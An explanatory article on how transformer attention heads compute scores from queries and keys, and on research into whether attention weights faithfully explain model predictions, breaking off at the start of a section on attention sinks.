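# Query-key interactions in transformer language and vision models: what attention heads compute and what attention weights do not show

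## How does an attention head decide where to read from?

A transformer is a neural network that holds one vector for each piece of its input and updates those vectors over a series of layers, each time using information from the other pieces. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture for language models and a common one for image models. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the input to another. For each position, a head assigns a share of its attention to every position it can read from. Researchers and developers often display these shares as an attention map, a shading over the words of a sentence or the regions of a photograph, and offer the map as an explanation of the model's output.

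How much an attention map can explain depends on how the head computes its attention weights. It does so by comparing vectors called queries and keys, and research on query-key interactions tries to establish which properties of the input make a particular query and key match. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines as the study of the mechanisms by which neural networks generalise. One of the field's two main approaches is reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, propose a function for each part and then test the proposal.

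### Tokens, patches and the residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits can look odd. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small language models in which the name "Ralph" is one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", otherwise. The transformer then uses a learned table to convert each token into a vector.

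Images need a different first step because comparing every pixel with every other pixel would take a great deal of computation. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels and some 2.5 billion pairs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the same picture yields 196 tokens and about 38,000 pairs. A linear projection turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, and the model puts one extra vector, the classification token, at the front of the sequence. The model uses the final state of that token to represent the whole image when it assigns a label. Once the image is a sequence of vectors, their Vision Transformer (ViT) follows the text architecture as closely as possible, so the same account of attention applies to both.

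The vector at each position is the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A standard layer has an attention part, with several heads working in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network, or MLP. The MLP acts on each position separately, so information can move between positions only through attention. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads in each attention layer. The smallest ViT has vectors of 768 numbers and twelve layers of twelve heads, or 144 heads in all.

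Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. By the middle of a network, the vector at a given word may therefore hold a good deal of information about other words, because earlier heads have copied it there. A head in a later layer compares these enriched vectors, but an attention map labels them with only the original words.

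### From queries and keys to a score

Each head has its own learned matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, project the residual stream down to a much smaller space of d_head dimensions, often 64 or 128. Write x_q for the residual stream at the position that is collecting information and x_k for the stream at a position it might read from. The head computes:

q = W_Q x_q (the query)

k = W_K x_k (the key)

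v = W_V x_k (the value)

The query specifies what would count as a match, the key is what the position offers for matching, and the value is what the position passes on if the head reads from it. To measure the match, the head multiplies query and key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of d_head. Substituting the definitions gives the attention score in terms of the residual stream alone:

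score = q^T k / √d_head = x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k / √d_head

In most models, a normalisation step rescales the stream before the head reads it, so x_q and x_k strictly mean the normalised vectors. Elhage and colleagues show that the neighbouring matrices can absorb everything in this step except the rescaling, and the equation keeps the same form.

Dividing by √d_head is meant to keep the spread of the dot products from growing with the number of dimensions. If the entries of q and k were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_head. With 64 dimensions, its standard deviation would be 8, and dividing by √64 would reduce that to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that unscaled products would push the softmax, which comes next, into a range where training signals almost vanish.

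The softmax turns scores into attention weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all positions available to the query:

weight of position j = e^(score j) / (sum of e^(score i) over all positions i)

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, projects it back up to the size of the residual stream with a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the stream at the query's position.

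For example, let d_head be 4, so that the divisor is 2, and let the query be (2, 0, 2, 0). The first three rows below show the keys at three positions, and the fourth shows a key that is added later.

| Key | Length of key | Dot product with query | Score | e^score | Weight among three keys | Weight among four keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2.24 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
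| (0, 3, 0, 1) | 3.16 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0, 0, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| (3, 0, 1, 0) | 3.16 | 8 | 4 | 54.60 | – | 0.83 |

If the values at the first three positions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted sum is about (0.91, 0.33), a blend of all three in which the first has the most weight. Without the division by 2, the scores would be 4, 0 and 2, and the weights would be more concentrated on the first position, at 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. Doubling the query has the same effect, so the length of a query controls how concentrated the head's weights are.

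Among the first three keys, (0, 3, 0, 1) is the longest but receives the least weight, because its nonzero entries are in the second and fourth coordinates, where the query is zero. The key (3, 0, 1, 0) has the same length and receives 83 per cent of the weight when it is added. A key's length magnifies its alignment with the query, but the alignment of (0, 3, 0, 1) is zero.

Because the score is a single number, it also doesn't show which coordinates produced the match. A key of (0, 5, 2, 0) would score 2, the same as (2, 1, 0, 0), but through the third coordinate instead of the first. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*.

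### Scores compete

The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If every score in the example rises by 5, to 7, 5 and 6, each exponential becomes e^5, or about 148, times larger. Their sum grows by the same factor, so the weights stay at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The ratio of any two weights is e raised to the difference of their scores, which for the first and third keys is e^1, or about 2.7.

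Adding the fourth key, with its score of 4, lowers the weight on the first key from 0.67 to 0.11, although neither that key nor the query has changed and their score is still 2. The first key still has 2.7 times the weight of the third, because the new key reduces both weights by the same factor. Removing a position has the opposite effect. If the first of the original three keys is blocked, its 0.67 is redistributed to the other two, whose weights rise to 0.27 and 0.73.

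An attention weight therefore depends on the scores of the other positions as well as its own. A strong match can get a weight of 0.11 if another position matches better, and a weak match can get 0.67 if the others are weaker still. The weights also cannot indicate that nothing matches, because they must sum to one even when every score is low. Scores are hard to compare between queries too. Adding a constant to all of one query's scores leaves its weights unchanged, so a score of 4 need not mean the same strength of match for two different queries. Elhage and colleagues note that there is no clearly right way to put different queries on a common scale.

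The same issue limits methods that explain individual scores. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split a score into contributions from pairs of properties, one at the query's position and one at the key's. They caution that this does not directly explain the attention pattern, because fully explaining why a head read from one position may include explaining why it did not read from the others. Their method exposes the negative contributions at those other positions, but a person still has to find the important ones by hand. The terminology can be confusing because some papers use "attention score" for the weight after the softmax, and Lee and colleagues also call the quantity before the softmax an attention logit.

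### Where to read and what to write

The query and key matrices appear in the score only as the product W_Q^T W_K. Elhage and colleagues treat this product as a single matrix, the QK matrix, which determines how the scores depend on the residual stream at the two positions. The value and output matrices likewise act only as the product W_O W_V, which defines the head's OV circuit. The QK matrix determines how much the head reads from each position, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes as a result. In principle, a head with a different OV circuit could have the same reading pattern but write something entirely different.

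Practical programs do not multiply W_Q and W_K together to form the QK matrix. For a ViT-Base head, that matrix would have 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000, whereas W_Q and W_K together have about 98,000. The product is still useful for analysis because it exposes structure. Its rank, the number of independent directions it can act on, is at most d_head. A ViT-Base head with 64 dimensions therefore ignores at least 704 of the 768 dimensions on the query side, and as many on the key side. A change to the stream confined to ignored directions does not affect any of the head's scores. The matrix is also not symmetric in general, so a noun may score highly as a key for a verb's query while the verb scores poorly as a key for the noun's. Analyses that use singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into ranked pairs of directions, start from this matrix.

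The split is easiest to see in one-layer models without MLPs, where each head's effect reduces to patterns of three tokens: an earlier source token, the present token, and a next token whose probability changes. The QK matrix links the present token to the source, and the OV circuit links the source to the prediction. Because neither depends on all three tokens, Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Both "in" and "at" read from "keep", and reading from "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay".

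The separation also allows a thought experiment in which we run a model once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights held fixed. In an attention-only model, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, which makes it much easier to trace. But the trace can't explain why the heads read where they did, because the attention weights were fixed in advance. In full-sized models, MLPs break the linearity, but each head can still be divided into a QK matrix and an OV circuit.

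Heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs are added together. Vaswani and colleagues described concatenating the outputs and multiplying them by one large matrix, which gives the same result because the matrix splits into one block per head. Heads can interact across layers, because an earlier head's output can alter a later head's queries, keys or values. Changes to the queries or keys affect where the later head reads, and induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, depend on this kind of interaction.

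### How position and masking enter

The score formula so far does not depend on word order, so each pair of tokens would keep its score if they changed places in the sentence. Designers therefore have to supply position separately, which they do in two main ways.

The older way adds a position vector to each embedding before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues used sine and cosine waves of many different frequencies, and found that learned vectors gave nearly identical results. If a position contributes a vector p, the dot product in a first-layer head expands into four terms:

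(x_q + p_q)^T W_QK (x_k + p_k) = x_q^T W_QK x_k + x_q^T W_QK p_k + p_q^T W_QK x_k + p_q^T W_QK p_k

where W_QK is the QK matrix. The first term matches content with content and the last matches position with position; the middle two are mixed. A head in which the last term dominates can read from, say, the preceding token regardless of what it is. Sinusoidal vectors make this easy to learn, since moving a fixed number of places along the sequence amounts to a fixed rotation of the position vector, and the QK matrix can supply that rotation.

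Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, applies the rotation directly in the attention computation. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes it as the most common strategy for standard multi-head attention. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating both vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so only the difference between their positions affects it. For example, if a single pair rotates 30 degrees per token, and the query and key are both (2, 0) before rotation, their dot product is 4 at the same position, 2 when they are two tokens apart, 0 at three tokens apart, and −4 at six. The dot product is the same for positions 10 and 13 as for positions 110 and 113.

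The pairs turn at different speeds. Pair number ℓ, counting from zero, turns by b^(−2ℓ/d) radians per token, where d is the number of dimensions and b is a constant called the base. With b = 10,000 and 64 dimensions, the fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 47,000. The slow pairs barely turn over short distances, so they can be used to match content. Some models also leave part of each vector unrotated. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the dot product for such a model as two sums, one over the rotated pairs, which depends on distance, and one over the remaining entries, which does not.

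With rotary encoding, a head in effect has a slightly different QK matrix for every distance between tokens, because a rotation that depends on that distance sits between W_Q^T and W_K. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that scores in such models reflect positional information that isn't in the residual stream, but they expect their approach to extend to all the common attention designs.

Masking determines which positions a head can read from. A model that generates text predicts each token from the ones before it, but during training it processes whole passages at once, so its heads must be prevented from reading later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of exactly zero. Under this method, called causal masking, the first token can read only from itself, with weight 1 whatever its score.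 The tenth can read from ten positions, including its own. Early tokens are therefore available to nearly every query in a passage, and late tokens to only a few.

The Vision Transformer has no mask. Every patch can read from every other patch, from itself and from the classification token, so each query in a 196-patch image has 197 candidates, and a head that spread its attention evenly would give each about 0.5 per cent. Text models need a causal mask only for generation, so the half of the original translation model that reads the source sentence has no mask either. The Vision Transformer also has to learn most of the spatial layout of an image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues numbered the patches in one long row and let the model learn the position vectors, which at the start of training contain no information about which patches are neighbours. Encodings designed for two dimensions did not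 significantly improve results.

### Features and interventions

To describe what a query and a key have matched on, researchers need to name what the vectors represent. They can rarely do this from single coordinates. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

The usual alternative is the feature, a direction in activation space that stands for some property of the input, such as "a person's name" or "text in French". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes this sense of "feature" from two others, an entry in a learned dictionary and a node in a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Networks also appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, a condition called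 superposition, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes as widely recognised. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so features interfere with one another.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector x and rewrites it approximately as

x ≈ b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + …

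where b is a constant vector, the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the a's say how strongly each one is present. Training pushes the sum to be close to x while keeping nearly all of the a's at zero. A researcher then inspects the inputs on which a given direction is active and gives it a label. The reconstruction always leaves some error, and a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the network uses the directions found. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats SAE features as candidates until causal tests support them.

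Those tests are interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and observes the effect on the output. One kind, ablation, removes an activation. For example, a researcher can set a head's output to zero or replace it with its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes using the average as slightly more principled, because zero is not a special value for the network. Ablation can understate a head's importance, because in some models other heads compensate when one is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backup heads restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

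Patching replaces an activation with one from a different run, which lets researchers ask a more specific question. To find where a model handles the identity of a landmark, they can run it on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one activation with its saved value, and check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and state a location, so patching components that represent only those facts should make no difference. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify the components that track language.

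The result depends on the direction of the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron responds to the combination. Putting corrupted activations for either the head or the neuron into a normal run spoils the answer, which shows that both are necessary. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron's normal activation is enough to recover the answer, but restoring only the head's is not, because "Peace" is still missing. The second test alone would therefore miss the head. If the circuit had two redundant heads, the second test would find them and the first would not.

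Results also depend on choices that papers often leave implicit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output measure and the reference data among them, and cites work in which patching changed behaviour by activating a pathway that the network did not normally use. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

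Steering strengthens or weakens a chosen direction within an activation while the model runs. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) credits Turner and colleagues with introducing it. Steering the whole residual stream affects both where heads read and what they write. Kamath and colleagues instead scale a feature only where it enters the keys of selected heads. This leaves those heads' values at that layer unchanged, so any change in the model's answer must start with a change in where they read.

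## Does a high attention weight mean that a token mattered?

People often read an attention map as a ranking of importance. If a model labels a film review as negative and the map highlights "waste", they conclude that "waste" was a main reason for the label. Some audits have relied on this reading. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which researchers used the attention on words such as "she" and "he" to verify gender bias in models that predict a person's occupation from a biography.

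Whether a high attention weight shows that a token mattered depends partly on what the explanation is for. A faithful explanation reflects what caused the model's output, while a plausible one makes sense to the person reading it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses gender needs a faithful explanation, because one that is merely plausible could mislead them. Researchers debated which kind attention provides, mainly between 2019 and 2022. Much of the early evidence comes from recurrent networks, an older design, and only partly applies to today's transformers.

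### Changing the weights without changing the prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The recurrent network processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each prediction has one set of attention weights, whereas a transformer has many sets, from many heads in many layers. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

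Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights were faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Two such measures are the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a very small change in the input word, and leave-one-out, which deletes the word and records how far the output moves. They compared how the measures ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08, on posts about baseball, to 0.47, on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. Between attention and leave-one-out, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

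When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the average τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

They also expected different weights to produce a different prediction. To test this, they kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each input. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the model's output was 0.01, near the negative end of the scale. Shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave 0.01. Many inputs in all the datasets had alternatives like this. The main exception was patients with diabetes, where a few words in the summary nearly determine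 the answer and moving the weight away from them changed the prediction.

One explanation is that the recurrent network mixes information from different words before the attention step, so the vector at "was" may contain information about "waste". In the extreme case where all the vectors are the same, every set of weights gives the same average.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found evidence for this explanation. They tested a weaker claim than Jain and Wallace did, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. For each input, they set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the final layer.

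Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights gave some indication of importance. But in recurrent models that attend over sentences, the predicted class stayed the same for 84 to 90 per cent of inputs whichever weight was removed. This may be partly because documents are redundant. For example, several sentences in a question about sport can each be enough to identify the topic.

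Serrano and Smith therefore also removed weights in order, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, the class should change after few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional network before the attention layer, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models with no such network, where each vector stands for only one word, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better, and the class changed after far fewer removals than in the other models.

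Attention weights were thus a reasonable guide only when the vectors had not yet mixed. Transformers mix their vectors at every layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, a transformer language model without a causal mask. A position's own token contributed steadily less to its vector with depth, although it usually remained the largest single contributor. The word printed under a position in an attention map therefore describes that position's vector less completely in later layers than in early ones.

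### Models trained to hide what they use

In both studies, the researchers imposed weights that the trained models had not produced themselves. Pruthi and colleagues instead trained models to produce misleading weights. They marked certain words in each input, such as gender words in a biography, and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention weight on the marked words)

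Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if half of the weight falls on marked words and 0.01 if 1% does. For BERT, they applied the penalty to the attention of the classification token, whose final state is used to make the prediction. An auditor might check each head separately, so in one version they penalised the head that gave the marked words the most weight.

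They chose tasks in which the marked words were necessary for high accuracy. In the sentiment task, for example, they attached a random sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and marked the whole review. A model that ignored the marked words could do no better than guess. The table shows the results for BERT with λ = 0.1. The weights come from the head that attended most to the marked words.

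| Task | Marked words | Accuracy without marked words | Accuracy, normal training | Weight on marked words, normal training | Accuracy with penalty | Weight on marked words with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.1% | under 0.001% |
| Gender of subject | Gender words | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment | The review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | under 0.01% |
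| Graduate admission | Percentile and rank | 68.2% | 74.7% | 28.9% | 76.7% | 0.6% |

The weight on the marked words fell almost to zero, but accuracy stayed well above the level the models reached without those words, so the models must still have been using them. Two smaller models did lose accuracy on the sentiment task, perhaps because they had too few parameters to satisfy both objectives.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the simpler models got around the penalty. In a recurrent model, information about the gender words had already spread to neighbouring positions. When they set the weights on those words to exactly zero after training, the model still correctly identified the subject's gender over 99 per cent of the time. A model that attends directly to separate word vectors can't spread information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. During training,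 the vectors for its gender words had grown much longer, which compensated for their tiny weights.

They then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66 per cent of the predictions with the original weights and for none with the manipulated weights, although both models relied on gender. The students also rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale. Three participants is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

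The experiment shows that an auditor can't rely on attention weights without knowing how the developer trained the model, though it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces deceptive weights.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, challenged Jain and Wallace's conclusion. They objected that no model had produced the alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace detached the weights and adjusted them separately for each input. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found it unsurprising that the search succeeded, because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which let the search vary 179 numbers to reproduce one output.

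Their other objection was that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", and either word alone would make the label negative. An explanation that cites "dreadful" is valid even though another could cite "boring".

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of when attention can serve as an explanation. One was to train the same model with equal attention weights on every word. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. Studying a model on a task for which it doesn't need attention reveals little about whether attention explains its decisions, so the paper dropped both datasets.

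They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights were quite stable on SST, a set of short film reviews. For patients without diabetes, the weights already differed a good deal between copies, which makes the very different alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less striking.

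The third test used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark words that are informative in themselves, the simpler network should score higher when guided by them. For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions but has attention weights as different as possible from the original's. Unlike the earlier search, this requires one set of parameters to work for every input. The table gives the F1 scores. The last four columns are for the simpler network, and each heading names the weights that guided it.

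| Dataset | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, equal weights | Guide: equal weights | Guide: weights it learned itself | Guide: recurrent model's weights | Guide: adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
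| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simpler network performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the recurrent model's weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights worked poorly on three of the datasets but as well as the originals on the anaemia data, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to that dataset's skew towards positive cases.

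But Wiegreffe and Pinter did find an adversarial model for every dataset that matched the original model's F1 score with substantially different attention weights, although the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's search. They acknowledge that this should concern anyone who looks to attention weights for the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Their defence of attention is stronger for plausible explanations, which need not be unique or reflect the model's actual computation.

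The guide test also doesn't settle whether attention weights are faithful. It shows that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but a second network's success with those words is not evidence that the first network depended on them. The argument about uniqueness covers the review with two damning words, but not the review in which the weight could move from "waste" to "was". The word "was" is not a plausible reason to classify a review as negative. It can take the weight only because its vector contains information from other words, so the label on the attention map is wrong.

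Bastings and Filippova argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) that people who want to know which input words mattered should use saliency methods, such as gradients and deletion tests, which are designed for this. These methods follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step of it. Saliency methods also have problems, and Jain and Wallace warn against treating gradients as the ground truth, so we can't tell from a low correlation between attention and gradients which of them is wrong. Removal tests like Serrano and Smith's are stronger evidence because they measure an effect on the model's decision directly. By 2022, the literature was spread across several research communities that had little contact with each other, and Bibal and colleagues wrote a survey, *Is Attention Explanation?*, to bring their results together.

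### A weight is half of a contribution

In a transformer, there is a more basic reason not to equate weight with importance. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and the product is what reaches the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output as a sum over positions:

output = weight 1 × f(x_1) + weight 2 × f(x_2) + weight 3 × f(x_3) + …

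where f(x) is the stream at a position after the value and output projections, or in other words after the OV circuit. They measure each position's contribution by the length, or norm, of its term in the sum. Take the three weights from the worked example in the previous section, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and suppose that the transformed vectors have lengths 0.1, 1 and 5. The contributions then have lengths 0.067, 0.24 and 0.45. The position with the smallest weight contributes the most, and the one with the largest weight contributes the least.

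Kobayashi and colleagues looked for this effect in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes a separator token that marks the end of each passage, and many heads give it a very large weight. The separator's transformed vector was short, and it tended to be shorter where the weight was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The heads were therefore taking little information from the separator despite its weight. Researchers now call tokens of this kind attention sinks. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary tokens (−0.06).

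Rare words also tended to have longer vectors than common ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT's attention layers thus reduce the influence of common words through the values, which a map of attention weights doesn't show.

The correction matters less when comparing ordinary words. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was about 22 per cent of their mean, so a word with ten times the weight of another would nearly always contribute more.

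Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English translation transformer to match each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate against matches made by people was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with contributions. A standard word-matching program had an error rate of 28.4 per cent.

The length of a contribution is still an imperfect measure of how much a token mattered, because it leaves out direction. If two positions contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contribution has length 3, but they sum to zero. The length also describes only what one head writes, which later layers may not use or may reverse.

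### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace found alternative weights by searching for them. Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives nearly always exist for long transformer inputs. They call attention weights identifiable if a head's output and value vectors determine them uniquely.

A head's attention weights cannot always be identified from its output, because different weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head reads from four positions with the two-dimensional values (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). With weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the output is (0.5, 0.5). With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the output is also (0.5, 0.5). The first attention map highlights the first two positions and the second highlights the last two, but the rest of the network receives the same vector.

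In general, a change to a row of weights leaves the output the same if the changes, multiplied by the values and added up, come to zero. If the values have d_v dimensions, this imposes at most d_v conditions. The changes must also add up to zero, because the weights must still sum to one. A row of n weights therefore has at least n − d_v − 1 independent changes that leave the output exactly the same. This minimum is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 in the small case, 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 for BERT's longest input of 512 tokens with 64-dimensional values, and 9,871 for an input of 10,000 tokens with 128-dimensional values. The weights must also stay positive, but the softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions is always possible.

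Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that this proof ignores how the head computes its weights. The alternative weights have to come from queries and keys, which also have a limited number of dimensions. If queries and keys have 64 dimensions, the table of scores, with a row for every query and a column for every key, has a rank of at most 64. Most tables of alternative weights would need scores of higher rank.

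They checked this on a small transformer trained to classify film reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 alternative tables of attention weights that left the head's output unchanged, then calculated the scores that would produce them. Every table of scores had a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of the alternative weights.

Their limit applies to the table as a whole. A head could produce any single row of weights if its keys could change freely, but a particular text fixes the keys, so the limit then affects each row as well. The possible rows of 512 weights form a 511-dimensional space, and varying a 64-dimensional query can reach a 64-dimensional part of it. The rows that give the same output form a 447-dimensional part. Since 64 and 447 add up to 511, the two parts generally meet only at isolated points, one of which is the row the head actually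 produced. A slightly different query would therefore normally change the output.

The reply weakens the claim that a head could just as well have attended elsewhere, but other alternatives might work even if random ones fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves describe the weights as prone to be non-unique, and propose smaller keys or larger values as a remedy. On ten classification datasets, smaller keys did not reduce accuracy and often increased it.

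Even if the weights are unique, part of each row may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues remove that part mathematically and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for inputs of up to 64 tokens, and the two diverge as inputs get longer. Effective attention lacks the peak on the separator token that ordinary attention shows in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) points out that effective attention weights can be negative or greater than one. They are therefore no longer proportions, which makes effective attention harder to read as a map.

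### Tests on large language models

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) examine whether attention weights can predict the effect of removing part of a language model's input. They want to find which earlier tokens influenced a passage that the model generated. The direct method is to delete tokens and measure the effect, but this takes many runs of the model. Averaging the attention weights over all heads takes much less computation, but earlier researchers found it unreliable.

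Their method, AT2, treats each head's weights as separate evidence. It learns how to combine the heads from a set of deletion experiments, so that heads whose weights predict the effects of deletion can count for more. AT2 performs about as well as methods that need many deletions for each new passage, with much less computation. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to remove the less important parts of the text supplied with a question, the model's answers improved.

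Attention weights in large language models therefore contain information about which tokens mattered. But the weights alone can't be used to tell which heads to trust, so the method has to learn that from interventions. This fits with Kobayashi and colleagues' results, since a plain average across heads counts a head that writes almost nothing as much as one that writes a great deal.

Another way to test the weights is to change them while a model is running. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-3.2 models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The researchers first check that their intervention has redistributed 16 to 24 per cent of the attention, then check whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could mean that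 the intervention had failed to move the weights. Even when the weights do move, the results need careful interpretation, because weight taken from one token goes to others, and a change in behaviour may come from the tokens that gained it.

Some researchers still regard attention maps as the readable part of a transformer. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) states that the attention pattern is already legible, because one can plot it and read it directly, and that the values are opaque. Oskin assumes this rather than showing it. The experiments change only the values, confining each entry to between 0 and 1 and training it to respond selectively. In models with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 per cent of the value entries became selective detectors of some property of the text.

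A plot of attention weights accurately shows which positions a head read from and in what proportions. It doesn't show how much each position contributed, or what other words had already been mixed into that position's vector. It also doesn't show which properties of the query and key matched, since different matches can produce the same score.

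## Why do heads attend so much to tokens that carry little content?

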